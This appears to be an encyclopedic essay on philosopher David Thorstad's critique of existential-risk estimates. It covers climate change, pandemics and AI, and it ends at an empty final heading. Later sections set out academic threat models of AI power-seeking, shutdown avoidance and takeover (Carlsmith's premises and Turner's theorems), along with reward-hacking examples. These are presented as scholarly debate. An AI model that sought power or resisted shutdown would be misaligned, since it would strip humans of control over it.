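# "Regression to the inscrutable": David Thorstad's critique of arguments for AI risk

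## What Thorstad means by the phrase, and where it comes from

"Regression to the inscrutable" is the philosopher David Thorstad's phrase for a pattern in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists worry about dangers that could wipe out humanity. Scientists can study some of these dangers, such as asteroids and climate change, fairly well, and the studies mostly suggest that humanity would survive them. Thorstad thinks that effective altruists, instead of becoming less worried overall, have come to focus on the dangers about which there is least evidence, above all artificial intelligence (AI), and that this is a mistake.

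Thorstad is an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University and came to the subject through a three-year postdoc at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research institute with ties to effective altruism. The contract reserved half of Thorstad's time for longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most in our most important decisions. In *David Thorstad*, a February 2025 episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast Bio(un)ethical, Thorstad recalled being impressed by effective altruism's work on poverty and disease but much less so by its turn to the far future, where the evidence seemed thinner. Thorstad has never been a member of the movement but gives money to some of its causes.

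The blog where much of this criticism appears began in 2022 as the Ineffective Altruism Blog and later became Reflective Altruism. Thorstad describes it as outreach, alongside the academic papers. In *New blog*, which announced it to effective altruists, Thorstad (2022) hoped that they would read it but also wanted to reach people outside the movement. In one long-running series, Thorstad examines what supports published estimates of the risk to humanity. According to Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the series covered climate change first, then AI, then biology.

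### Why the size of a risk matters so much to longtermists

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed 99% of people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that going from 99% dead to 100% dead would be a far greater loss than going from peace to 99% dead, because extinction would also prevent all future people from living. Longtermists have built on this argument.

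In 2021 the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued that cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would, in expectation, save far more lives than the best charities that hand out antimalarial bed nets. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Thorstad mentions 10³⁰ future beings as the sort of number longtermists have in mind, which makes the expected gain 10⁻⁸ × 10³⁰, or 10²² lives.

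But the result depends on how much risk there is to remove. If extinction is a hundred times less likely than people think, halving the risk does a hundred times less good. Thorstad holds that existential risks are low enough, and the available ways of reducing them weak enough, that malaria prevention does more good in some cases. A dispute about whether a probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 therefore directly affects where the money should go.

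Pierson and Gibert write that Open Philanthropy, the movement's major funder, increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, although most of the movement's funding in 2022 still went to global health and well-being.

### The definition, and a complaint that resembles it

In the interview, the hosts read out a definition from Thorstad's writing, that effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". Pierson paraphrased this as the idea that most existential risk supposedly comes from abstract sources such as superintelligent AI, and little from measurable ones such as climate change. Thorstad then discussed the idea in those terms.

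Scrutable risks, in this vocabulary, are risks that researchers can check against data, track records and tested models, while inscrutable risks largely lack such checks. The difference is a matter of degree, and people who take AI risk seriously also acknowledge it. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* notes that people who study climate change have models with some demonstrated validity, records of how people and other species coped with past changes in temperature, and precise concepts such as "sea level". People who study existential risk from AI have far less of all this.

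In the interview, Thorstad goes through the possible causes of human extinction. Disease has almost never driven a mammal species extinct, and an asteroid strike is improbable. Nuclear war sounded like a plausible way for everyone to die until effective altruists themselves showed how hard it is to get from a nuclear war to extinction, and Thorstad gives them credit for this. The prediction of doom now rests on future biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, about which nobody has much evidence either way. Thorstad compares the situation to the boy who cried wolf.

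Thorstad also accuses effective altruists of retreating to something vague or untestable when someone challenges their arguments, which is a different accusation from regression to the inscrutable, though the two are easy to confuse. Earlier in the same interview, Thorstad describes pressing effective altruists for a detailed argument that a pandemic could end humanity, and hearing that the details were an information hazard, meaning information that could cause harm if published. This comes up in an exchange about the movement's track record, and Thorstad does not connect it to regression to the inscrutable. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) uses the name "nontrivial probability gambit" for a related manoeuvre, answering a challenge to a claim by saying that the claim still deserves some probability.

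The two complaints need different evidence. Regression to the inscrutable concerns how a community spreads its confidence over many risks, and it could occur even if no member ever evaded a question. Evasion under challenge happens in a particular argument, and a person could do it while defending a claim about asteroids. Honest error alone might even produce the regression. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) argues that when people rank threats by rough estimates, the threats with the largest errors are the most likely to rank at the top, and those tend to be the least studied.

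### Ord's table

The pattern is easiest to see in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
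| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) | 1 in 10 |
| All sources, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

The first five rows add up to about 0.2%. Ord puts the risk from AI alone at 10%, about forty-five times as much. He also assigns a 1 in 30 chance to unforeseen human-made dangers, perhaps the least scrutable risks of all. That is more than thirty times his figure for climate change.

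Ord warned readers not to rely on his exact figures. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he offered them only to convey "the right order of magnitude". The pattern holds despite this caveat, because his estimates for climate change and AI differ by two orders of magnitude.

Thorstad's definition includes the word "increasing", though, and a single table cannot show an increase. The table shows that Ord places most of his confidence in the inscrutable risks, but not that he used to place it in asteroids or climate change and moved it when the case for worrying about them failed. Evidence of change over time has to come from the community, such as the growth in grants or the surveys that Pierson and Gibert cite, in which a growing share of effective altruists since 2015 have put causes such as AI risk first. Even this evidence is indirect. A funder might switch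 to AI because few others were paying for the work, without having changed its mind about how likely any catastrophe was. AI has also changed a great deal since 2015, which could raise people's concern whatever they had learned about the climate.

### Climate change as the model case

Thorstad began with climate change because the evidence there is relatively good. In the discussion under the blog's announcement, which already outlines most of the later critique, Thorstad told a reader that climate risks are among the easiest to study empirically and that a frequently cited estimate of them seemed much too high. Engineered pandemics and AI would come later and need more care, because evidence about them is harder to get.

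The estimate was Ord's 1 in 1,000. Thorstad compared it with *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report that John Halstead, a researcher within effective altruism, published in 2022. Halstead begins with estimates of recoverable fossil fuels, which range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. Burning it all would require much better technology for extracting coal and a dramatic slowdown in low-carbon energy, despite existing government support. Current policy once seemed to imply 4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, but Halstead puts the most likely figure at about 2.7°C, with roughly a 5% chance of 4°C. He puts the chance of 6°C, which once seemed more than 10%, at well below 1%.

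Halstead then modelled the ways warming might kill everyone directly and could not get the probability above about 1 in 100,000 over all future time. For indirect routes, such as a great-power war that climate change helps cause, Halstead's best guess was of the same order of magnitude, with an upper limit of around 1 in 1,000.

Ord's number is therefore roughly a hundred times Halstead's best guess. It is also at the top of the range that Halstead could make sense of, so the report counts against Ord's estimate without refuting it. One commenter on the blog's announcement said a fair comparison should mention that Ord adjusted a prior (the probability given to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion) for human extinction, whereas Halstead worked through scenarios.

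According to Thorstad, claims that various familiar dangers would wipe out humanity looked strong at first, then failed one after another when people examined the evidence. Thorstad concludes from cases like this that we should be more suspicious of similar claims about dangers with hardly any evidence, which nobody can check in the same way. Whether the probabilities work this way is disputed.

Several readers objected to the climate case itself. Noah Scales, commenting on Thorstad's announcement in December 2022, complained that Thorstad had merely judged one effective altruist by the standard of another, when mainstream climate researchers see more danger than either. Scales predicted that, on the present course, the Earth would be uninhabitable for any large group of people by 2100. Critics in the discussion of Halstead's report said that Halstead had become the movement's default authority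 on climate without proper challenge from people trained in climate science and policy, and had passed over much of the existing work on climate catastrophe. Another reader found it hard to justify the less than 0.001% chance of runaway warming implied by Halstead's figures, even granting the evidence from climate models that it will not happen.

The complaint about who reviewed whom is fair, but it does not identify an error in the figures. *The most important climate change uncertainty* raises a more specific worry. Economic models of climate damage leave out war and mass migration because both are very hard to model, so the models can't be used to estimate how likely either is. They may predict a modest loss of income well, but they are little use for predicting the collapse of societies. The paper adds that this gap is no reason to think collapse is likely.

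Thorstad replied to the commenters that worst cases deserve real concern, but that extinction is very unlikely even in those cases. This is a good reply to someone who expects extinction. Scales did not quite expect it, and allowed that a few people might survive underground or in a space station. But an existential catastrophe can also be a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and Thorstad's reply does not address that possibility.

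Thorstad's comparison with climate change is strongest on physics and direct routes to extinction, where researchers have data and the estimates have come down. The remaining worry is that climate change could lead to extinction indirectly, through war, migration and failing states. Those routes are nearly as inscrutable as the risks Thorstad contrasts with climate change.

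## Does ruling out familiar risks make obscure ones more likely?

Even if climate change, asteroids and the other well-studied dangers are very unlikely to end humanity, effective altruists could still be right to worry most about AI. Pierson and Gibert pressed Thorstad on this in their interview, and he conceded a good deal.

Pierson started from a maxim that Thorstad often repeats, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Researchers have the evidence to play down the risks from asteroids and climate change, but not those from AI or engineered pandemics. Pierson argued that any remaining worry therefore belongs mostly with the risks that are hardest to rule out. Someone could accept this, think the overall risk is low, and still rank the dangers much as effective altruists do.

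Thorstad agrees that if there is a substantial near-term existential risk, it has to come from exotic sources, because the familiar ones can't produce it, but does not accept that there is such a risk. Without evidence about the exotic sources, Thorstad sees no reason to give them much probability, and thinks that when the more plausible stories failed, estimates for the rest should have gone down "pretty heavily, too".

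Gibert compared the situation to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each belief seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. If the author rechecks the first 50 of 5,000 sentences and finds them all correct, it would be odd to become more suspicious of each remaining sentence just because the mistakes must be somewhere. Gibert wondered whether effective altruists were doing something similar.

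Thorstad thought that ruling out familiar risks does make obscure ones more likely, but he qualified this when Gibert asked about a book of 50 sentences whose author has checked 49. If the author knows that one of the 50 is false, it must be the last one, but otherwise the 49 correct sentences are no reason to suspect it. Similarly, someone who takes it as given that existential risk this century is high, and then rules out every scrutable cause, can rightly infer that the danger is inscrutable. Without that assumption, they should conclude that the total risk is lower than it seemed.

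Gibert added that authors have independent grounds for expecting mistakes, whereas longtermists' only grounds for expecting a catastrophe are the separate arguments about each danger. Thorstad agreed. There is excellent evidence that something will end humanity eventually, but not that it will be one of the ten dangers on a particular list.

### Shares and totals

An invented example shows the difference between the two inferences. Five independent risks each have a 2% chance of ending humanity this century, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Researchers then study four of the risks and cut each to 0.01%, but learn nothing about the fifth.

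| | Each of the four | The fifth | Total | The fifth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 20% |
| After the research | 0.01% | 2% | 2.04% | 98% |
| After the research, holding the total at 9.6% | 0.01% | 9.6% | 9.6% | over 99% |

In the second row, the estimate for the fifth risk is unchanged. It makes up 98% of the total only because the estimates for the other four have fallen almost to zero. An outsider who looked at rankings, or at how a funder divided its money, would see concern shifting to the least understood risk, even though no one has made a mistake. The case for working on the fifth risk rather than buying bed nets is as strong as before.

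The third row differs because keeping the total at 9.6% means raising the estimate of the fifth risk almost fivefold without having learned anything about it. Justifying that would require evidence that the total is high, beyond the arguments about the five individual risks.

Thorstad's phrase "increasing confidence" could describe either row, but only the third row describes an error. An effective altruist who worries about AI because of arguments about AI isn't making that error, even if those arguments are bad.

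### Whether false alarms count against the next warning

In the second row the fifth risk stays at 2%. Thorstad thinks ruling out the other four should lower it too. This is good reasoning if the same method produced all five warnings, since each false alarm is then evidence against the method. How far the fifth risk should fall depends on how confidently the warnings were stated.

Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that a method for spotting threats has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each threat it picks out has a 40% chance of being real, and if it is unsound, none of them are. The method picks out five threats, so each starts with a 20% chance of being real (half of 40%). Four then turn out to be harmless. This was certain to happen if the method is unsound, but had only about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) if it is sound. The probability that the method is sound therefore falls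 from 50% to about 11.5%, and the probability that the fifth threat is real falls from 20% to about 4.6%.

The effect nearly disappears if the 40% is changed to 4%. Even a sound method would produce four harmless threats about 85% of the time, so that result is only weak evidence that the method is unsound. The probability of the fifth threat falls from 2% to about 1.8%.

The villagers in the fable had reason to stop listening because the boy claimed each time that a wolf was there. If he had said each time that there was a 4% chance of a wolf, four nights without one would have been poor grounds for ignoring him. Ord's table gives no familiar danger a probability above 1 in 1,000. He should therefore have expected all of them to prove harmless, so it hardly counts against him if they do.

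A habit of exaggeration would be more damaging. If someone had estimated four risks at a hundred times what researchers later found, it would be sensible to discount their fifth estimate heavily, even if all the estimates were small. So far, such a comparison seems possible only for climate change, and even there Halstead's report did not rule out Ord's estimate.

Thorstad's inference also requires the warnings to share a method. Astronomers judge the danger from asteroids by counting the objects that cross Earth's orbit, and learning that few of them are large has no bearing on whether people could control a very capable AI. The inference is stronger against people who moved from one frightening technology to the next, relying on similar speculative arguments each time.

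### Garfinkel's explanation

The researcher Ben Garfinkel described the same pattern in May 2022, in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, and explained it without supposing that anyone had reasoned badly. Garfinkel argues that when people first hear of certain dangers, it is reasonable for them to think there is about a 10% probability that the danger is major, meaning that it would lead to an existential catastrophe by default. If they could then get much clearer about it, they would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried and a 10% chance of becoming much more worried. So they will usually end up less worried about the dangers they can get clearer about, while staying at about 10% for the others.

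Garfinkel uses overpopulation as an example of a danger that faded. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that it would soon bring disaster, and Garfinkel thinks someone reading *The Population Bomb* for the first time could reasonably have put the probability at about 10%. That estimate was not unreasonable just because the fear turned out to be wrong.

The arithmetic supports this account. If researchers can settle four independent risks but not a fifth, and each starts with a 10% chance of being serious, the chance that all four prove minor is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In that case, a perfectly careful person would end up with four risks near zero and the obscure one still at 10%.

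In the discussion below the post, Garfinkel offered an analogy with two slot machines. Each either always pays out or never does, and the player starts 90% sure that each is a dud. The player never sees the payout, but the first machine has a model number, so the player can ring the manufacturer. The second has no markings. The player will probably soon learn that the first machine is a dud, while still giving the second a 10% chance of paying out. A rational player would then prefer the second machine because it can't be investigated.

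Garfinkel concludes that the community's special fear of AI "might largely reflect the fact that it's hard to analyze", but that the fear may still be reasonable. People can be right to worry now even if they expect to look over-worried in hindsight, because there is a small chance that a clearer understanding would make the risk look much worse. Garfinkel exempts people who think the existing arguments about AI are already close to decisive, since they don't regard the matter as unclear.

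One reader thought that far more than nine in ten of the dangers that at first provoke a "maybe" would later seem implausible. If 99% of them fell to a 1% probability and the remaining 1% rose to certainty, the right starting point would be about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant the 10% only for the few most plausible candidates, and that something like honeybee collapse should start below 1%. Another reader argued that if people may well build AI more powerful than themselves this century, that alone is worrying, and a starting point of 50% "might not be unreasonable". Garfinkel starts lower, and suspects that much of the disagreement about AI comes from these different starting points, because the evidence is too weak to change anyone's estimate much.

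Another commenter asked why none of the dangers that researchers can analyse has turned out to be both real and easy to confirm. If one had, everyone would worry about it instead of the obscure ones. Garfinkel answered that the list of plausible candidates is very short, perhaps nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. The account depends on the list being short. If there were fifty independent, analysable candidates, each with a 10% chance of being serious, the chance that all would prove minor would be about 0.5%, and a long run of false alarms would suggest that the 10% estimate had been too high.

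Even a short run of false alarms is slight evidence that the obscure risk is less likely. If we treat the 10% as coming from ten earlier scares, one of which was real, four more false alarms lower it to one in fourteen, or about 7%. Someone who accepts Garfinkel's account should therefore concede something to Thorstad, though far less than Thorstad wants, and the obscure risk would still top the list.

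### Do surveys show that the total is high?

The reader who preferred 2% allowed that 10% could be justified if many people who have thought hard about a danger remain worried about it. Pierson put a similar argument to Thorstad. If people outside the movement also think existential risk is high, their opinion might be the independent evidence that the third row of the table requires.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, by Coleman and colleagues, reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American gave humanity a 5% chance of going extinct this century. A forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 recruited experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting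 Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Even the superforecasters' figure is a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 that Pierson offered as a contrast.

Pierson asked whether all these people were getting it wrong. "More or less," Thorstad said. Their answers vary widely, as one would expect if they contained a lot of bias and noise and very little knowledge. Thorstad thinks averaging doesn't help, because when the true probability is tiny, the people who give large numbers dominate the average. Superforecasters have shown that they can predict events up to a year or two ahead, but that is no reason to trust them about the end of humanity.

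Thorstad is right that the forecasts vary widely. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the tournament's forecasts into annual risks and left out the few people who answered exactly zero. The forecast at the 95th percentile was about 68,000 times the one at the 5th percentile. For extinction caused by AI, the ratio was 489,000.

The complaint about averaging is only partly right. Large answers do swamp small ones in a mean, especially for the least likely events. In Grilo's figures, the mean annual risk of extinction is 0.165%, almost six times the median of 0.0287%. For natural disasters other than disease, where the forecasts were much lower, the mean is about 130 times the median. But Coleman and colleagues and the tournament's organisers reported medians, and a median of 6% doesn't change if an expert says 90% instead of 9%.

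A median can still be badly wrong if most people err in the same direction, and the wording of the question seems to affect the public's answers enormously. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal quotes a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the tournament. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. Either way, the public's 5% is very weak evidence.

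An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the wording to affect the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the follow-up tested only the public. The experts' estimates are also weaker as independent evidence because about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, which could mean that a general sense of danger influenced all their answers.

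Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had called such tournaments a poor fit for existential risk in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, because forecasters wait so long to learn whether they were right.

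The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are known so far. Participants who did better on these short-range questions did not hold systematically higher or lower views of existential risk. This supports Thorstad's doubt that short-range skill can show whose long-range forecasts to believe. But the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, so disagreement alone does not make an aggregate worthless.

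The superforecasters were less worried about AI than the experts, and they also underestimated its progress more. They had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Fast progress does not necessarily mean danger, but people who expect slow progress have another reason to expect little danger by 2100, and here the expectation of slow progress was wrong.

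If the forecasts are mostly noise, they are no better as evidence that the total risk is low than as evidence that it is high. Thorstad argues that it is low from the record of other species, many of which last for millions of years. A species with an expected lifespan of a million years faces an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. This record is good evidence about asteroids, volcanoes and natural disease, but much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, which no earlier species had.

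## The two main cases: engineered pandemics and AI

Engineered pandemics and AI account for most of the risk in Ord's table, at 1 in 30 and 1 in 10. In both debates, Thorstad has asked for a detailed argument that the danger is existential. Effective altruists have published several such arguments about AI but much less about pandemics, and some of them have deliberately held back.

### Ord's 1 in 30

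In December 2023 Thorstad reviewed the case *The Precipice* makes for the 1 in 30 estimate and found little support for it. Ord begins with laboratory accidents. Dangerous microbes have escaped repeatedly, and he concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for work on anything as bad as the 1918 flu. Thorstad replies that another pandemic like the one in 1918 would not be an existential catastrophe. A thousand-page report on the riskiest kind of virus research, commissioned by the US government, does not mention existential risk. The worst outcome modelled in the report was 80 million deaths, about 1% of the people now alive.

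Ord then notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories, and he suggests that a state could be driven to build a disease that threatens everyone because it wants a deterrent. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how badly the Soviet programme went. One expert concluded that in twenty years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. States that want a deterrent also have nuclear weapons already, and these are easier to aim than a disease.

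Ord's last worry is that biotechnology is becoming cheap enough for small groups to use. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas and tried to make a biological weapon. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. He adds that, whatever such a group wants, Ord needed to show that it will soon have the means to destroy humanity, but Ord only asks what will happen when it does.

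Thorstad also gives positive reasons for doubt. He notes that disease rarely causes extinctions, and that the only confirmed case among mammals is a species of rat on Christmas Island. He also points out that many specialists are sceptical. Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who studied the risks of synthetic biology, expect any bioterrorist attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the popular scenarios suggest.

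The Soviet programme is better evidence about engineered diseases than the rat is, though its scientists were working with the biology of the 1980s. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in a comment on the post by arguing that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is now, and that even if we knew it would be, there would be no empirical support for it yet. Another reader replied that data could still help, since researchers could check, for example, whether laboratory accidents have become more common as DNA sequencing has become cheaper. The same reader added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, but still found Ord's 3% "ad hoc and opaque".

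Ord's much smaller estimate for natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000, led to a sharper exchange. Thorstad wrote that nobody thinks 10,000 "random re-rolls" of COVID-19 would produce a single existential catastrophe. Byrnes called this very misleading, because COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected and the worry is about much deadlier diseases. Byrnes proposed imagining 10,000 different natural pandemics instead, and asking how many would kill more than half of those infected, or more than 90%, and what would happen next. The other reader agreed that these were the right questions, and took Thorstad's complaint to be that Ord hadn't addressed them.

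Byrnes is right about the thought experiment, which also treats Ord's figure for a century as if it were for one outbreak. If a century brought four pandemics, only about one in 40,000 pandemics would need to be catastrophic to match Ord's figure, and intuitions about COVID-19 can't rule that out. But Thorstad can fairly say that Ord gives no reason to prefer 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Ord hasn't supported the 1 in 30 figure either, but that doesn't show that the true figure is tiny.

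### Arguments that nobody will publish

Effective altruists may have a better argument that they haven't made public. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he had asked a very high-ranking effective altruist why they didn't take their fears about pandemics to the CIA, and got no response. Another told him that they understood why he couldn't believe them without the details, and that they accepted that.

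Some effective altruists have made a similar complaint. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish write on the Effective Altruism Forum that most of the community knows there may be an existential threat from biology but not much more. They say that people who aren't already experts are told to stay away from the subject. When someone says "Info hazard!", the discussion ends, and nobody can explain why because the explanation might also be hazardous.

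A detailed account of how a disease could kill everyone would help someone who wanted to try it, which is a sound reason not to publish one. Even if others would work out the method in ten years anyway, publishing it today would give an attacker ten more years to use it.

Secrecy gives outsiders no reason to believe the conclusion, since they would hear the same thing if the hidden argument were weak. An independent body could read the argument in confidence and report only whether it holds up. Thorstad suggested something like this, with a leading government health agency or the CIA as the reviewer, and says that the people he approached refused. Keeping the argument from the public is reasonable, but refusing a confidential review is harder to defend. The secrecy also leaves effective altruists trying to divide money between biology and AI without being able to discuss how the worst biological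 cases would happen.

The risk from engineered pandemics is therefore not inscrutable in principle, but some of the evidence is secret and some depends on technology that nobody has built yet.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The case about AI is easier to examine because its defenders have written it down. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets it out as six premises about what will happen by 2070. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers, including Thorstad, to give their own probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

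| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that plan and act become possible and affordable | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 20% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 30% |
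| This goes so far that humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 0.5% |
| Losing control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's total is about 250,000 times Thorstad's, and Carlsmith later raised his to more than 10%. They nearly agree on whether the technology is possible, with Thorstad slightly more confident. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth rows, which together account for a factor of 32,000. Among other reviewers, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave more than 77%, while Garfinkel, whose explanation of speculative risks is much kinder to effective altruists than Thorstad's, gave 0.4%.

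These numbers are guesses, but they show where people disagree. No one could make such a table for an argument about pandemics that its supporters keep private.

Thorstad's main complaint was that Carlsmith never showed that AI systems would try to take power from humanity. Carlsmith argued mostly that power would be useful to them, but Thorstad pointed out in a 2023 blog post that more power would also be useful to toddlers and toads.

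### The 2026 paper on power-seeking

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), which follows a November 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, develops this complaint. Its target is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power. People often defend a mild version, that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. This doesn't imply that most agents would pursue power, let alone a dangerous amount of it.

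The argument for catastrophe depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and the expectation of failure is only part of the reason.

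One defence of the strong claim starts from misalignment, meaning that an AI system has goals its makers would not want. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned without threatening anyone. The argument works only if systems care far too little about avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or want something else so much that it outweighs everything.

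Defenders point to rewards that fail to capture what people want. Researchers rewarded one program for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They also point to goals that change in new settings. A program that learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests when there were plenty of keys. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that modern language models understand a great deal about morality and what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

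The GPT-4o test is weak evidence. A chat reply shows that a model can recognise the right answer, but not what it would do if it had a goal and the means to pursue it. Thorstad notes earlier in the paper that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. His stronger point is that nobody has yet observed a failure of this kind anywhere near the scale the argument requires.

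### What the theorems prove

Other defenders have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and V\* is the total reward the agent can get from there by acting as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still gain, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In this sense, a state has a lot of power if the agent can do well from it under many different rewards.

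Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most rewards, where "most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. To see why, suppose a very patient agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states, and 6 give the highest reward to being switched off. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on.

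Thorstad has three objections. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and it takes a further argument to show that agents would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would gather resources, leaving less for everyone else, but do not prove it. By power they mean only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent could want in order to save the whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has also argued that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with.

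Thorstad also thinks that, if the counting argument worked, the problem would be easy to fix. Engineers could replace the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With 97 such states and three others, 97% of the possible reward assignments put the highest reward in Dreamland, so by that argument most agents should go there. If a clever agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

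His third and most damaging objection is that how an agent would behave with shuffled values is little evidence of how it will behave with the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shufflings of his values would make him a criminal. But his actual values aren't a matter of luck, because his upbringing shaped them, as training shapes an AI system's values.

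Thorstad concludes from this that the bare idea of an intelligent agent with goals is not enough to show that AI systems will be dangerous. The argument also needs a definition of "power" and specific assumptions about how people build and train the systems, both of which researchers can work on.

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that two journals in a row had rejected the paper on power-seeking. One editor worried that even a critical article might lend legitimacy to pseudoscience. Thorstad shares much of this attitude, and will answer defenders of AI risk arguments in journals but not on internet forums. But if journals refuse to publish either side, the subject will stay little studied even if it can be studied.

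### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith has given the best direct answer to this line of criticism, though he concedes a lot to it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he lists what a rational AI system would weigh before trying to take over the world: how satisfied it would be otherwise, how much it would value the result, how much it dislikes the steps required, its chance of success, and how bad failure would be. These factors can weigh against a takeover, as they do for a person who wants a coffee.

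According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments get round this by assuming a system so capable that it could take over very easily and in many ways. Even a slight preference for the result might then be enough, and if one route involved something the system was unwilling to do, it could find another. When takeover is harder, the argument becomes much less clear. Carlsmith also agrees that counting possible motives matters little if training can select the right ones, but he calls it a "notably open empirical question" whether training can do so.

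Replying to a reader who had cited Thorstad, Carlsmith called the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of the 2021 report, but he defended the basic idea. He argued that most people don't devote their lives to becoming billionaires, because the effort is too great for the likely return, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

The cheque example doesn't address Thorstad's point about the bank, because crossing a street hurts nobody. But it does count against the inference that because people mostly don't seek power, AI systems won't either. People face laws, rivals and a high chance of failure, all of which would matter less to a system that could overpower everyone. The dispute therefore depends on how well training can shape an AI system's motives and how powerful such systems will become.

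### Is the speed of AI progress still inscrutable?

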